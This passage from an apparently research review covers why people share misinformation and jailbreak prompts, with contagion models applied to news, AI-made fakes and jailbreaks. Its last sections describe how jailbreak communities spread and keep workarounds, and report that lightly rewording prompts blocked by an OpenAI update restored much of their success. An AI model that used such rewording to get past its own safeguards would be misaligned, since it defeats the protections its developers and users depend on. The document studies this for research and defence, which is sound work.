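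Researchers test this idea with an accuracy prompt. Before the sharing task, they typically ask a random half of the participants to judge whether a single unrelated headline is accurate. Participants learn nothing from this about the headlines that follow, so if they then share less false news, it is probably because the question drew their attention to accuracy. The usual measure is sharing discernment, the difference between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones.

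The group that developed the prompts pooled 20 of its own experiments, with 26,863 participants. On a 100-point scale, the average willingness to share false headlines was about 34 without a prompt and 31 with one. For true headlines it was about 40 either way. Discernment rose by 72%, a large percentage mainly because it started so low. The prompts worked best on headlines people found implausible, as the theory predicts, so they would probably do little against a convincing deepfake.

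Researchers disagree about how large the effect of accuracy prompts is and how long it lasts. In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) compare a well-known experiment by Pennycook's team, in which a prompt multiplied discernment by 2.8, with another team's replication, in which it multiplied discernment by only 1.4. Measured as d, a gap in standard deviations, discernment with a prompt was 0.14 in both experiments. Without one, it was 0.05 in the original and 0.10 in the replication. The results therefore differ mostly because of the people who saw no prompt, and the effect was small in both experiments. Ceylan and colleagues also think the effect fades quickly as old habits return. The pooled experiments showed no significant fading, but they followed people only through sessions of 20 to 30 headlines.

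Researchers also disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on American Republicans. Martel, Rathje and colleagues tested this in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, an adversarial collaboration in which researchers on opposing sides agreed on a joint test. They analysed 21 studies with 27,828 participants in 70 different ways, and the prompts improved discernment every time, including among Republicans. The analysis did not settle whether the prompts work equally well on both parties.

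### Habit and reward

Ceylan and colleagues argue instead that sharing becomes a habit. Platforms reward people with likes and comments for posts that attract attention, and after enough repetition people share automatically, without considering the content. Across four studies, they showed 2,476 people headlines laid out like Facebook posts and asked whether they would share each one. They measured habit by how strongly participants agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do automatically".

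In the first study, with 200 people, those with strong sharing habits shared 43% of the true headlines and 38% of the false ones. The 15% of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 37% of the false headlines shared. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned participants their habits. People who say they share news without thinking will presumably also share more headlines in a study.

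The fourth study tested rewards directly. The researchers randomly divided 601 people into three groups and had them decide whether to share 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and for declining to share false ones. A second earned points for the opposite, and a third earned nothing. Everyone then judged 16 new headlines with no points on offer:

| Training | True headlines shared afterwards | False headlines shared afterwards |
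|---|---|---|
| Points for accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| No points | 40% | 24% |
| Points for falsehood | 54% | 33% |

Rewards clearly changed behaviour even after they had stopped. People who had earned points for accuracy shared many more true headlines than people who had earned nothing, but just as many false ones. Points for falsehood increased sharing of both kinds. The experiment is better evidence that rewards make people share more than that they teach people to avoid falsehoods. It also only weakly resembles years of using Facebook, because the unrewarded test came immediately after the training, and some participants may simply have kept playing the game they had just learned.

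Other parts of the paper have serious problems. *Report #12* (2025) from Transparent Replications, a project that checks psychology studies, examined the second study, in which half of the 839 participants rated the accuracy of every headline before deciding what to share. This reduced the share of false headlines that people passed on from 13% to 9%. The study found no sign that the benefit differed between people with strong and weak sharing habits. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that thinking about accuracy doesn't deter the most habitual sharers, but the result could just as well mean that it helped both groups.

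The evaluators at Transparent Replications also found that one of the four habit questions mistakenly asked about reading news, not sharing it. The "weak habit" group was defined by a score below the lowest possible, so its figures are a statistical model's predictions for a score nobody could get. The evaluators judged the evidence inadequate and decided against repeating the study. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious many of these faults are. A quicker check of the other three studies found many of the same faults in the first and third, and fewer in the reward experiment. The paper's summary of the first study is also inconsistent, because its overall figure for the proportion of false headlines shared (5%) is lower than its figure for either the weak or the strong habit group.

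### Politics and amusement

People also share news that favors their own side. In Ceylan and colleagues' third study, participants with strong habits shared 45% of the headlines that matched their politics and 16% of those that didn't. All the headlines were factually correct but slanted, so this shows a preference for politically agreeable news, not false news. The pooled accuracy-prompt experiments allow a rough comparison between the influence of politics and that of accuracy. Before any prompt, willingness to share was about 10 points higher on the 100-point scale for headlines that suited people's politics, and about five points higher for true headlines.

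*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites an analysis in which partisan motives explained the sharing of misinformation better than any other single account. It also notes that extreme partisans may spread clearly false claims to support their own group or destabilise opponents. Prompting people to think about accuracy cannot stop those who already know a claim is false and want to share it anyway.

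People also share claims without believing them because they are amused or unsure. *No one is immune to misinformation*, a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, found that 24% were willing to share possible misinformation and 31% had shared something they later learned was false. Asked why they had shared claims they weren't sure about, about 38% said they wanted a second opinion, 37% that the claim seemed interesting, and 12% that it was entertaining. These subscribers probably forward more claims for checking than most people do. Someone who receives a claim with a request for a second opinion may well pass it on without that request.

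The evidence that people share for amusement comes more from their behavior than from their own accounts. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI fakes on X were more often about entertainment than other misleading posts were, and that less believable posts got more likes. An experiment suggests that amusement plays a smaller role. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults short silent videos of everyday scenes and asked how likely they would be to share each one in a chat with family or friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, entertainment videos averaged 2.63, about the same as environmental videos of subjects such as glaciers and hurricanes (2.59) and higher than health videos (2.09). However, none of the clips was a joke about a politician or a striking fake of a news event, so the experiment probably understates how much amusement helps images spread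 on X.

### AI-made items without labels

None of these explanations depends on AI. To test whether people treat AI-made items differently, researchers have to show them both AI-made and human-made versions without saying which is which, because a label could have its own effect. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, labelling AI-written headlines lowered willingness to share them by 0.1 on a six-point scale, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

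The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026), found practically no difference in people's willingness to share AI-made and human-made news. It surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person saw eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, half of them false. Half were human-made, and the other half were versions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written and illustrated from a headline. Nobody saw both versions of the same story. On a four-point scale, willingness to share averaged 1.86 for AI-made items and 1.84 for human-made ones. The difference between true items (1.93) and false ones (1.76) was larger but still small. People also found the AI-made items very slightly more believable.

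A sample this large can detect very small effects, and a difference of 0.02 is too small to matter. The experiment fairly tests whether AI wording and pictures make a given claim easier to spread, but it doesn't test the new kinds of claim that AI makes possible, such as a video of an event nobody filmed. Local experts translated the items from English, which may have reduced differences in style. Stefkovics and Gere add that the survey covered one much-discussed war, and that people's answers are an imperfect guide to what they share.

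Xue and colleagues came closer to testing realistic video. They made 21 pairs of clips, each matching a video from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney with real footage on the same topic. In November 2025, each participant watched nine AI-made and nine real clips. Willingness to share averaged 2.39 out of 7 for the AI-made clips and 2.48 for the real ones, a gap of about 0.06 standard deviations. AI-made clips scored slightly higher among the environmental videos.

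Before answering the sharing question, participants guessed whether each clip was AI-made and said how sure they were. They guessed correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Overconfident participants were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were AI-made. This suggests that people's beliefs about a video's origin affect sharing more than its actual origin does. But Xue and colleagues note that their results are correlations, and that the question prompted participants to think about a clip's origin, which few people do while scrolling through a feed.

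In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) also found that sharing depended on belief, as participants were less willing to share posts they thought were AI-made. (This is a different team from the one that collected jailbreak prompts in 2023.) They recruited 765 people online in the United States, India and Singapore, along with 20 students, and showed each person 30 unlabelled posts. Participants may dislike AI content, or they may suspect AI when a post is poor in other ways, since many gave a mismatch between text and picture as their reason for suspecting it.

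People were sometimes willing to share posts they thought were AI-made. Shen and colleagues selected 100 posts that participants were about equally sure were AI-made. Average willingness to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for the 50 posts people most wanted to share and 0.05 for the other 50. The popular posts had pictures that matched their text, a stronger emotional effect, and more credibility, but the comparison doesn't show which feature made people want to share them.

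Unlike the experiments, platform data show AI-made posts being shared more. AI fakes on X got about 16% more reposts than comparable misleading posts, and *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that among prominent TikTok search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, posts with AI imagery were shared about 1.15 times as often as others. The most likely explanation is that the experiments compared AI-made and human-made items on the same subject, whereas people on platforms choose what to make. They can create more dramatic scenes than any camera has caught, and feeds may then favour those posts. If so, the extra sharing comes from what people use AI to depict, and matching by subject removed most of that effect from the experiments. The platform figures may also reflect differences the researchers didn't measure, such as who was posting.

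### Money

Money probably matters more to people who make false content than to people who pass it on. X's payments for views give users a reason to post whatever draws attention, whether or not it is true. In the offers that Molas and Lopes found on Telegram, buyers with political aims pay people to make content to order, and those people need not share the buyers' views. Generative AI makes both kinds of work easier, since a person can produce many versions and see which one succeeds.

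The reward experiment gives a hint of what payment might do, because its points worked much as views do on a platform. People who earned points for sharing false headlines shared more of everything, and they kept doing so when the points stopped. But participants earned only points and a chance to win $20, and they shared headlines that the researchers had supplied. People whose income depends on views also decide what to make, and a study of sharing provides little evidence about that. It is also impossible to tell from posts alone which were written for money, because people seeking views for income and people seeking them for influence can publish the same picture.

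### What the sharer risks

Someone who shares a jailbreak gives others a working tool and gets credit for it, but the developer may also see the post and patch the model. Whether the person welcomes a patch depends on why they shared the jailbreak. Some of Inie's interviewees wanted developers and the public to learn about weaknesses. One argued that people had to hear about a type of attack that had no fix, because some applications weren't safe to build without one. Someone like him publishes to get the weakness patched. A far-right user who needs the same workaround next week would lose it to a patch, and the easiest way to avoid that is not to share it. Researchers sometimes withhold jailbreaks too, but they do it to keep others from using them before a fix exists.

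People can also get credit without revealing their prompts by posting only the output. A screenshot of a funny answer or a forbidden picture shows that the poster succeeded, but not necessarily how. Inie and colleagues found that most of the hobbyists' knowledge circulated as screenshots. The far-right groups posted pictures freely but shared prompts in private. Collections of prompt texts miss this kind of sharing, though records of AI-made images capture some of it.

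A false image keeps working however many people post it, so there is no reason to hold it back. Sharers also lose almost nothing if it turns out to be fake, because they can delete it or say it was a joke, and in many cases nobody will ask. Even people who subscribe to a fact-checking newsletter often share false claims by mistake. The main restraint seems to be that most people don't want to share most things. In the European experiment, only 26% of answers about false items and 34% of answers about true ones showed any willingness to share. To spread, a fake therefore needs to interest only a small fraction of the people who see it.

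## Contagion models tested against sharing data

A fake that only one viewer in 50 wants to share can still spread widely, as long as each sharer shows it to more than 50 people who haven't seen it. Epidemics grow in the same way, and contagion models from epidemiology describe that growth mathematically. These models fit sharing only if items spread by contact, with one person passing an item to the next. Researchers have tested that assumption mostly on ordinary news, pictures and videos, many of them from before Twitter became X.

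### The SIR model

The standard model of an epidemic sorts people into three groups. Susceptible people could catch the disease, infected people can pass it on, and recovered people can do neither. For sharing, the infected are the people currently passing an item on, and the recovered are those who have lost interest. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, set out the equations. Take N people, of whom S are susceptible, I are infected and Z have recovered. (The usual letter for the recovered is R, which would clash with the reproduction number.)

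- dS/dt = −βSI/N
- dI/dt = βSI/N − γI
- dZ/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people each sharer would pass the item to per day if everyone were still susceptible, and γ is the rate at which sharers stop. A sharer stays active for 1/γ days on average, so the initial reproduction number R is β/γ.

Suppose one person in a group of 10,000 starts sharing a picture, and each sharer passes it to 0.6 people a day for an average of five days. Then β is 0.6, γ is 0.2 and R is 3. At first the number of sharers doubles about every 1.7 days. Growth stops when a third of the group is still susceptible, because each sharer then produces one replacement. At that peak, about 30% of the group is sharing.

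The model also gives the share of people who end up with the picture. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time and leaves dS/dZ = −RS/N, so S = N exp(−RZ/N) if almost everyone starts out susceptible. At the end nobody is sharing, so everyone is either susceptible or recovered, and the final share of people reached, z, satisfies z = 1 − exp(−Rz). The picture reaches about 94% of people if R = 3 and about 31% if R = 1.2. In the second case, if sharers still stay active for five days, the doubling time is 17 days and no more than 1.5% of the group ever shares at once.

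These figures depend on the assumption that anyone in the group can meet anyone else, which is a poor description of a social network. A close fit to past data doesn't show that the assumption is right. Cannarella and Spechler modified the model so that people leave a social network because others have left, and fitted it to Google searches for MySpace with 75% less error than the standard SIR model. They then fitted it to searches for Facebook and forecast that Facebook would shrink to 20% of its peak by December 2014, but it kept growing. Many processes produce a curve that rises and then falls, so matching the curve is weak evidence for any one of them.

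### Below the threshold

Suppose each post leads on average to R reposts. When R is below 1, each generation of reposts is on average smaller than the last. One original post leads to R reposts, those lead to R² more, and so on, so the expected size of the cascade is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). If R is 0.9, the average cascade has 10 posts. Halving R to 0.45 cuts that to about 1.8.

Halving R has less effect when R is far from 1. Cutting it from 3 to 1.5 lowers the share of users eventually reached in the SIR model from 94% to 58%, and cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the average cascade from 1.7 posts to 1.25. A measure that makes people half as likely to share therefore does the most good when R is slightly above or below 1.

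Cascades are also more uneven than their average size suggests. If the number of reposts each sharer produces follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent rare events, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of items get no reposts, and a few large cascades bring the average cascade size up to 10.

Researchers cannot estimate R by averaging over a single finished cascade. In a tree of n posts, every post except the first has exactly one parent, so the average number of children per post is (n − 1)/n, however the item spread. For any cascade of 1,001 posts, that average is 0.999. To estimate R, researchers have to follow many items, including those that fail to spread, or measure growth early in a cascade.

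### Simple contagion, complex contagion and broadcast

The SIR model assumes simple contagion, in which each exposure to a sharer has an independent chance μ of passing the item on. After k exposures, the chance that a person has adopted it is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. If μ is 10%, the chance is 10% after one exposure, 19% after two and 27% after three.

The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy set out the idea of complex contagion in *Complex contagions and the weakness of long ties* (2007). Some behaviour looks risky or odd until several acquaintances take it up, so a single exposure has little effect. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (Andres, Ódor and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a person adopts a behaviour once the proportion of their contacts who have adopted it passes a set threshold. Someone with ten contacts and a threshold of 25%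 adopts after the third contact does.

The difference matters most for links between separate groups. Suppose one member of a chat group for AI hobbyists also belongs to a cooking group that has no other connection to the hobbyists. Under simple contagion, that person may be enough to spread a prompt to the cooking group. Under complex contagion, the prompt probably won't spread among the cooks, because none of them hears about it from a second person. People with many contacts tend to catch a simple contagion early, but a complex one reaches them only after a large proportion of their contacts have adopted it.

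In a broadcast, a person's chance of adopting does not depend on how many of their contacts have adopted. Andres and colleagues model such outside influences, including advertising and news, as "spontaneous adoption" at a constant rate.

| | Simple contagion | Complex contagion | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adopting as more contacts adopt | Rises from the first contact, by less each time | Stays near zero, then jumps at a threshold | Doesn't change |
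| Links between separate groups | Carry the item easily | Rarely carry it | Don't matter |
| Typical cascade | Many branches over several generations | Many branches within close-knit groups | Most reposts come directly from one source |

To tell these apart, researchers need to know whom each person is connected to, when each contact adopted, and when the person did, if ever. Andres and colleagues tested whether such data are enough by simulating all three processes on artificial networks. When they knew the strength of each process in advance, their best method identified the right one 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a simpler test with only two processes, its accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, when simple and complex contagion were both very fast, because people then adopt right after their first contact does. Processes are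 harder to identify in real data because researchers don't know their strengths in advance.

### Large cascades on Twitter

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, examined how often popular items spread by broadcast. They collected about 1.2 billion tweets, posted from July 2011 to June 2012, that linked to 622 million items on popular sites for news, videos, pictures and petitions. If people the poster followed had already posted the same item, Goel and colleagues usually treated the most recent of them as the source, unless the post credited somebody else.

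They then calculated each cascade's structural virality, the average number of steps between two people in the tree. A large pure broadcast scores about 2, because any two reposters are both one step from the source. Branching trees score higher. (The Reddit study by Chauhan and colleagues treats a score near 1 as a sign of broadcast, but only a cascade of two posts scores 1.)

The average cascade had 1.3 posts, which implies an R of about 0.23 by the branching formula. About 99% of posts were originals or direct reposts of an original. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, which left 219,855 to study.

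Even the biggest of these were mostly broadcasts. Picture and video cascades with at least 10,000 reposts had a median structural virality below 3. Petitions scored 7 to 8, equivalent to a tree that branches for three or four generations. For pictures and videos, size was almost uncorrelated with structural virality. In a sample of cascades of 100 to 1,000 posts, structural virality ranged from about 2 to 34, but the growth curves of the lowest- and highest-scoring cascades had nearly the same shape. An S-shaped curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then levels off, is therefore poor evidence of contagion, although researchers have often treated it as a sign.

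Goel and colleagues also tested whether a simple contagion model could produce the same cascades, running about 100 billion simulations on networks of 25 million people. The model couldn't reproduce them when everyone had a similar number of contacts. It came much closer when a few accounts had up to a million followers and R was about 0.5. An item with that R dies out on average, but occasionally it reaches an account with a huge following, which broadcasts it. Large cascades can therefore occur with R well below 1, and a single cascade can combine contagion and broadcast. But the model didn't reproduce the great variety of cascade shapes in the real data.

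The same data give an R of 0.23 by the simple formula and 0.5 in a simulation chosen to match the large cascades. Goel and colleagues also cite earlier estimates of about 0.14 for links between blogs and 0.99 for chain letters. Because R varies with both the model and the kind of content, an estimate means little unless both are specified.

### True and false news

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 Twitter cascades that began between 2006 and 2017 and carried stories investigated by at least one of six fact-checking organisations. False stories spread further and faster than true ones. The largest 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000 and took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500.

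The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so audience size can't explain the gap. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted even after adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verification. False stories also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, which suggests that novelty plays a part, although the study can't show that it causes the extra sharing. The stories aren't typical of news, because even the true ones had made someone suspicious enough to check.

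Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories travelled in longer chains and spread more from person to person than by broadcast alone. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data and found that the differences in shape almost disappeared when they compared only cascades of the same size. According to Stanford News (2021), a true story and a false one that had each reached 100 people could not be told apart by their patterns of spread. When Juul and Ugander made the same comparison using data from Goel and colleagues, the differences between videos, pictures, news and petitions remained.

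The branching model shows how false cascades could be deeper simply because they were bigger. If each sharer produces a Poisson number of further sharers with mean R, the probability of a particular tree of n posts is R^(n−1) × e^(−Rn), multiplied by a term that depends only on the tree's shape. Changing R makes large trees more or less common, but it doesn't change the odds of each shape among trees of the same size. Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, and that false news is mainly more infectious. If so, a platform that warned people about stories with long sharing chains would flag popular true stories as readily as equally popular false ones.

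All these comparisons of shape rely on trees that researchers had to infer. Vosoughi and colleagues assumed that people retweet only from accounts they follow. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt about 28,000 of the same cascades under nine settings. The settings varied the weight given to two assumptions, that people repost from accounts with many followers and that they repost from whoever posted most recently. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, reconstructions of the same cascade had few links in common, with an overlap below 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical. Giving more weight to recent posts made the reconstructed cascades deeper.

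DeVerna and colleagues don't claim that their method is more accurate than the original method, because no public data show the true paths. Facebook's internal records wouldn't fully settle the question either. If someone sees a friend's repost and then clicks the share button on the original post, no one can tell from the click which of the two persuaded them. Cascade size can be measured directly because the platform counts reposts, so the finding that false cascades were larger is much more reliable than any finding about their depth.

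### Reproduction numbers for whole platforms

In *The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic*, Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) fitted models to the growing number of people posting about COVID-19 on five platforms between 1 January and 14 February 2020. They counted people as infected after their first post on the subject and did not trace cascades. They estimated R with both the SIR model and a simpler growth formula that describes the curve without assuming how people influence each other.

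| Platform | R from the growth formula | R from the SIR model |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42–1.52 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.44–1.51 | 2.4–2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.56–1.70 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Twitter | 1.65–2.06 | 4.0–5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.02–2.64 | 110–160 |

The two models' ranges for R don't overlap for any platform. For Twitter, an R of 1.85 would mean that the subject eventually reached 75% of susceptible people, and an R of 4.5 would mean it reached 99%. Each range reflects only the uncertainty within its model, which is much smaller than the disagreement between the models. Cinelli and colleagues call the SIR figure for Instagram unrealistic because the number of new posters there jumped too abruptly for a model of gradual spread.

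Contact between users may not have been the main cause of any of this growth. The World Health Organization published its first situation report on the virus on 20 January, around the time that posting changed on all five platforms, and people could hear the news on television without seeing anyone post. The Twitter data began only on 27 January, so the Twitter estimate of R missed the early growth, when R is easiest to measure.

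Cinelli and colleagues sorted posts by whether they linked to reliable or questionable news sources. On each platform, the two groups grew in similar patterns and differed mainly in volume. This fits the conclusion that true and false news spread in similar ways, although a questionable outlet can publish a true story. Posts with questionable links drew about four times as many reactions as posts with reliable links on Gab, a site popular with the far right, but only about half as many on Reddit.

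### Limited attention

In *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits*, Lerman (2016) argues that simple contagion models predict outbreaks far larger than the real ones. Her main example is Digg, a site where users voted for news stories and followed one another. Even its biggest story, the death of Michael Jackson, drew votes from about 5% of active users. The next biggest reached fewer than 2%, and most stories on the front page reached fewer than 0.1%.

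Lerman attributes the gap between predicted and real outbreak sizes to how people respond to repeated exposure. In the standard model, a person who ignores an item may still pick it up from another friend. When researchers simulated Digg users who never responded to an item after ignoring it once, outbreaks were about a tenth of the size the standard model predicts, matching real outbreaks.

The likely reason is that people have too much to read. In an experiment with a list of 100 items, those at the top got three to five times as much attention as those around the middle. On a feed that shows the newest posts first, each item soon sinks, and it sinks fastest for people who follow many accounts. People with many contacts are often the first to catch a disease in an epidemic, but Twitter and Digg users who followed many accounts were less likely than others to respond to any particular item.

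This can make simple contagion look complex. Suppose half the users follow few accounts and have a 5% chance of sharing an item each time they see it, but never see it more than three times. The other half follow many accounts and have a 1% chance per exposure. The average chance of sharing is 3% after one exposure, 5.9% after two and 8.6% after three. After four it drops to 3.9%, because only the second half see the item that often. The average rises and then falls, even though each exposure raises every individual's chance of sharing. Lerman argues that this kind of averaging explains why other researchers saw signs of complex contagion in Twitter hashtags.

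Her evidence counts more against virus-like numbers than against the idea that posts spread by contact. The model she favours still treats each exposure as an independent chance to share, but adds the odds that a person notices the post, which depend on the website. *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (2013) likewise argues that whatever a site displays most prominently will dominate what spreads there. Both works describe older feeds ordered by time, and a modern feed that picks posts by predicted interest would give different numbers.

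### Friends who are already alike

A network can look as if something is spreading through it when nobody has influenced anybody. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian. They may instead have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills may have made them both jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey would help protect Ian only if Joey's example was the cause.

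Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. In a hypothetical population, 20% of people are AI enthusiasts, who are friends only with one another and each have a 50% chance of trying a new jailbreak. Everyone else has a 1% chance. Even if no one ever mentions the jailbreak to a friend, a person whose friend has tried it has a 46% chance of trying it too, compared with 6.5% for a person whose friend hasn't. A researcher who saw only who was friends with whom and who had tried the jailbreak could easily conclude that it was highly contagious.

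Shalizi and Thomas prove that this problem is general. If an unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and how people behave, then a friend's past behaviour helps to predict a person's future behaviour, whether or not the friend influences them. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Statistical adjustment works only if the recorded traits capture everything relevant about the unrecorded one.

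Shalizi and Thomas also tested a method for detecting influence that relies on one-sided friendships, in which one person names another as a friend but isn't named back. If influence is real, it should run mainly towards the person who did the naming. Earlier researchers had used such an asymmetry to argue that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found the asymmetry.

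*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains that shared surroundings cause a similar problem, because connected people often experience the same events. For jailbreaks, the obvious shared event is the release of a new model.

Experiments avoid both problems. *Product diffusion through on-demand information-seeking behaviour* describes a study in which researchers told randomly chosen people about a new product and used voucher codes to track who took it up. Because the first people were chosen at random, similarity between friends could not explain who was told first. Researchers could run a similar experiment with harmless content, but they could hardly give working jailbreaks to randomly chosen strangers.

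### Jailbreak prompts

None of the jailbreak collections described earlier fits a contagion model to people's adoption of prompts. Shen and colleagues recorded which account posted each prompt and when, but not who had copied it from whom. The PrompTrend team left tracing prompts over time to future work, and part of the daily series in *JailbreaksOverTime* comes from votes. Their data couldn't support a trustworthy estimate of the reproduction number (R) anyway. The "Basic" family came from 39 accounts, so if each account after the first had copied one earlier account, the average number of copies per account would be 38/39, or 0.97, however infectious the prompt was. The 23-day average lag before prompts reached websites doesn't help either, since it only records the order of sightings.

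It isn't clear whether jailbreaks would spread by simple or complex contagion. A prompt is quick to test, so one exposure could be enough, as in simple contagion. But people may need encouragement from several others before they join a closed group or risk a paid account, as in complex contagion. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018), a study of 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook, found that items spread more slowly when taking part required more effort, and that people were more likely to join when staying out carried a social penalty. Copying a prompt takes little effort, but most people face no social penalty for ignoring one. If jailbreaks are increasingly automated routines, as Bitsight reported, the effort may be rising.

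The SIR model has no real equivalent of a patch, because each person in the model recovers separately. A patch stops everyone at once, including people who have never heard of the prompt. In the earlier example with R = 3, a patch on day 10 would hold the number of adopters at about 80 of the 10,000 people, and a patch on day 15 would hold it at about 560. Without a patch, it would reach about 9,400.

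Patching a model against a jailbreak prompt leaves people's interest and skill intact. Suppose a patch blocks a prompt on day 10, and on day 12 someone posts a reworded version. If everyone who was sharing the old prompt on day 10 switches to the new one, the spread continues from where it stopped, two days late. Epidemiologists would call this a new strain that escapes immunity, but viruses mutate by accident, while people reword prompts on purpose and can test each version before posting it. A patch also covers only one company's service, so the same prompt may still work on another.

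Ranked lists also complicate contagion models, because sites such as FlowGPT spread prompts without contact between users. If 200 people a day visit a page and 5% copy a particular prompt, it gains 10 users a day regardless of how many it already has. If those users also vote for it, it may rise in the ranking and attract new users faster. The growth curve then bends upward as in an epidemic, though no user has passed the prompt to another. Ranking had a strong effect on Digg, which moved stories with enough votes to the front page, where everyone could see them. Those stories formed a separate peak of larger outbreaks in Lerman's data.

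Movement between groups is also more irregular than the SIR model assumes. In *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula*, Johnson and Velásquez (2020) studied COVID-19 content on several platforms and found that links between online communities are brief, forming and breaking about as quickly as the content spreads. They argue that the usual formula for R therefore needs changing. Jailbreak groups probably behave like this too, since an invitation link may connect a Discord server to a Reddit forum for a few days and then expire.

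The closest thing to a fitted model covers AI agents rather than people. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) studied 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents over the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents set up by people. They used an SIS model, in which recovered communities become susceptible again, to follow mentions of capabilities such as programming tools, automated trading and software exploits. They estimated R at 3.53 for capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, 2.33 for benign ones and 1.26 for risky ones. But their formula, R = 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents who had mentioned a capability, gives a value above 1 whenever anyone mentions it, as they acknowledge. In an SIS model, f should also be the share active at one time, which is usually smaller than the share who have ever mentioned something, so the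 estimates are probably too high. To check whether anything was spreading, they shuffled the timestamps 1,000 times and looked for patterns in the real data that rarely appeared in the shuffled data. Dual-use (p < 0.001) and benign capabilities (p = 0.005) passed this test. Risky ones, the category closest to jailbreaks, failed it (p = 0.993), so those agents may simply have brought up the same subjects independently. *Behind the Prompt* also states that cutting transmission by 70% would leave R above 1 in every category, but by the paper's own rule R would fall to 0.70 for benign capabilities and 0.38 for risky ones.

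### AI-made falsehoods

AI-made fakes fit contagion models better than jailbreaks do in one respect. Nobody can switch them off for everyone at once, so people lose interest one at a time, much as patients recover. But models that let items spread only along follower links miss much of how people now come across them. DeVerna and colleagues cite figures showing that at least half of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. Only 17% of the time people spend on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, goes to content from friends.

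A feed can start many small cascades by broadcasting a post to a large audience. Suppose a feed shows a fake post to a million people, 0.1% of them repost it, and each repost leads to an average of 0.5 more among followers (R = 0.5). The 1,000 initial reposts lead to about 1,000 more. With R this low, halving the feed's audience would reduce the total from 2,000 to 1,000, while making followers half as likely to repost would reduce it only to about 1,330.

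Feed algorithms also respond to sharing, so each share may bring a post to strangers as well as to the sharer's followers. An R estimated from repost counts combines both effects, so a change to the ranking could quickly raise or lower it even if the fake and the users stayed the same.

The 16% repost advantage that Drolsbach and colleagues found for AI fakes is difficult to interpret. In the branching model, where each post or repost leads to R further reposts on average, the expected number of reposts per original post is R/(1 − R), so a rise in R from 0.50 to 0.54 would be enough to produce that advantage. A feed that showed AI fakes to 16% more people would also produce it, even if no one was more inclined to share them. Novelty might raise R, since AI can depict events that nobody has filmed and false stories on Twitter tended to be novel. The public data aren't sufficient to distinguish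 these explanations.

Health agencies have also relied on broadcasts. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* found that 91% of retweets came directly from the original tweet. That share depends on how the researchers rebuilt the cascades, but if it is roughly right, most people who retweeted information about the epidemic got it from the source rather than through a chain of friends.

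## What happened after patches, community bans and private disclosure

In principle, a patch disables a jailbreak prompt for everyone, but real patches don't block every attempt. The evidence on patches, forum closures and private disclosure consists mostly of before-and-after comparisons, which are easy to misread. People tend to act against something when it is most popular, and its popularity is then likely to decline anyway. A new model or a burst of press coverage may also arrive in the same week as the remedy.

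### OpenAI's update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreak prompts from the largest families, with the same forbidden questions, on OpenAI's March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time.

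The prompts and questions stayed the same, so the drop must have come from the model or from filters that OpenAI ran with it. The model still answered about 41% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so it hadn't become more cautious in general. But it refused even harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they were attached to one of the failed prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. Lightly rewording the prompts restored much of the loss, raising the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

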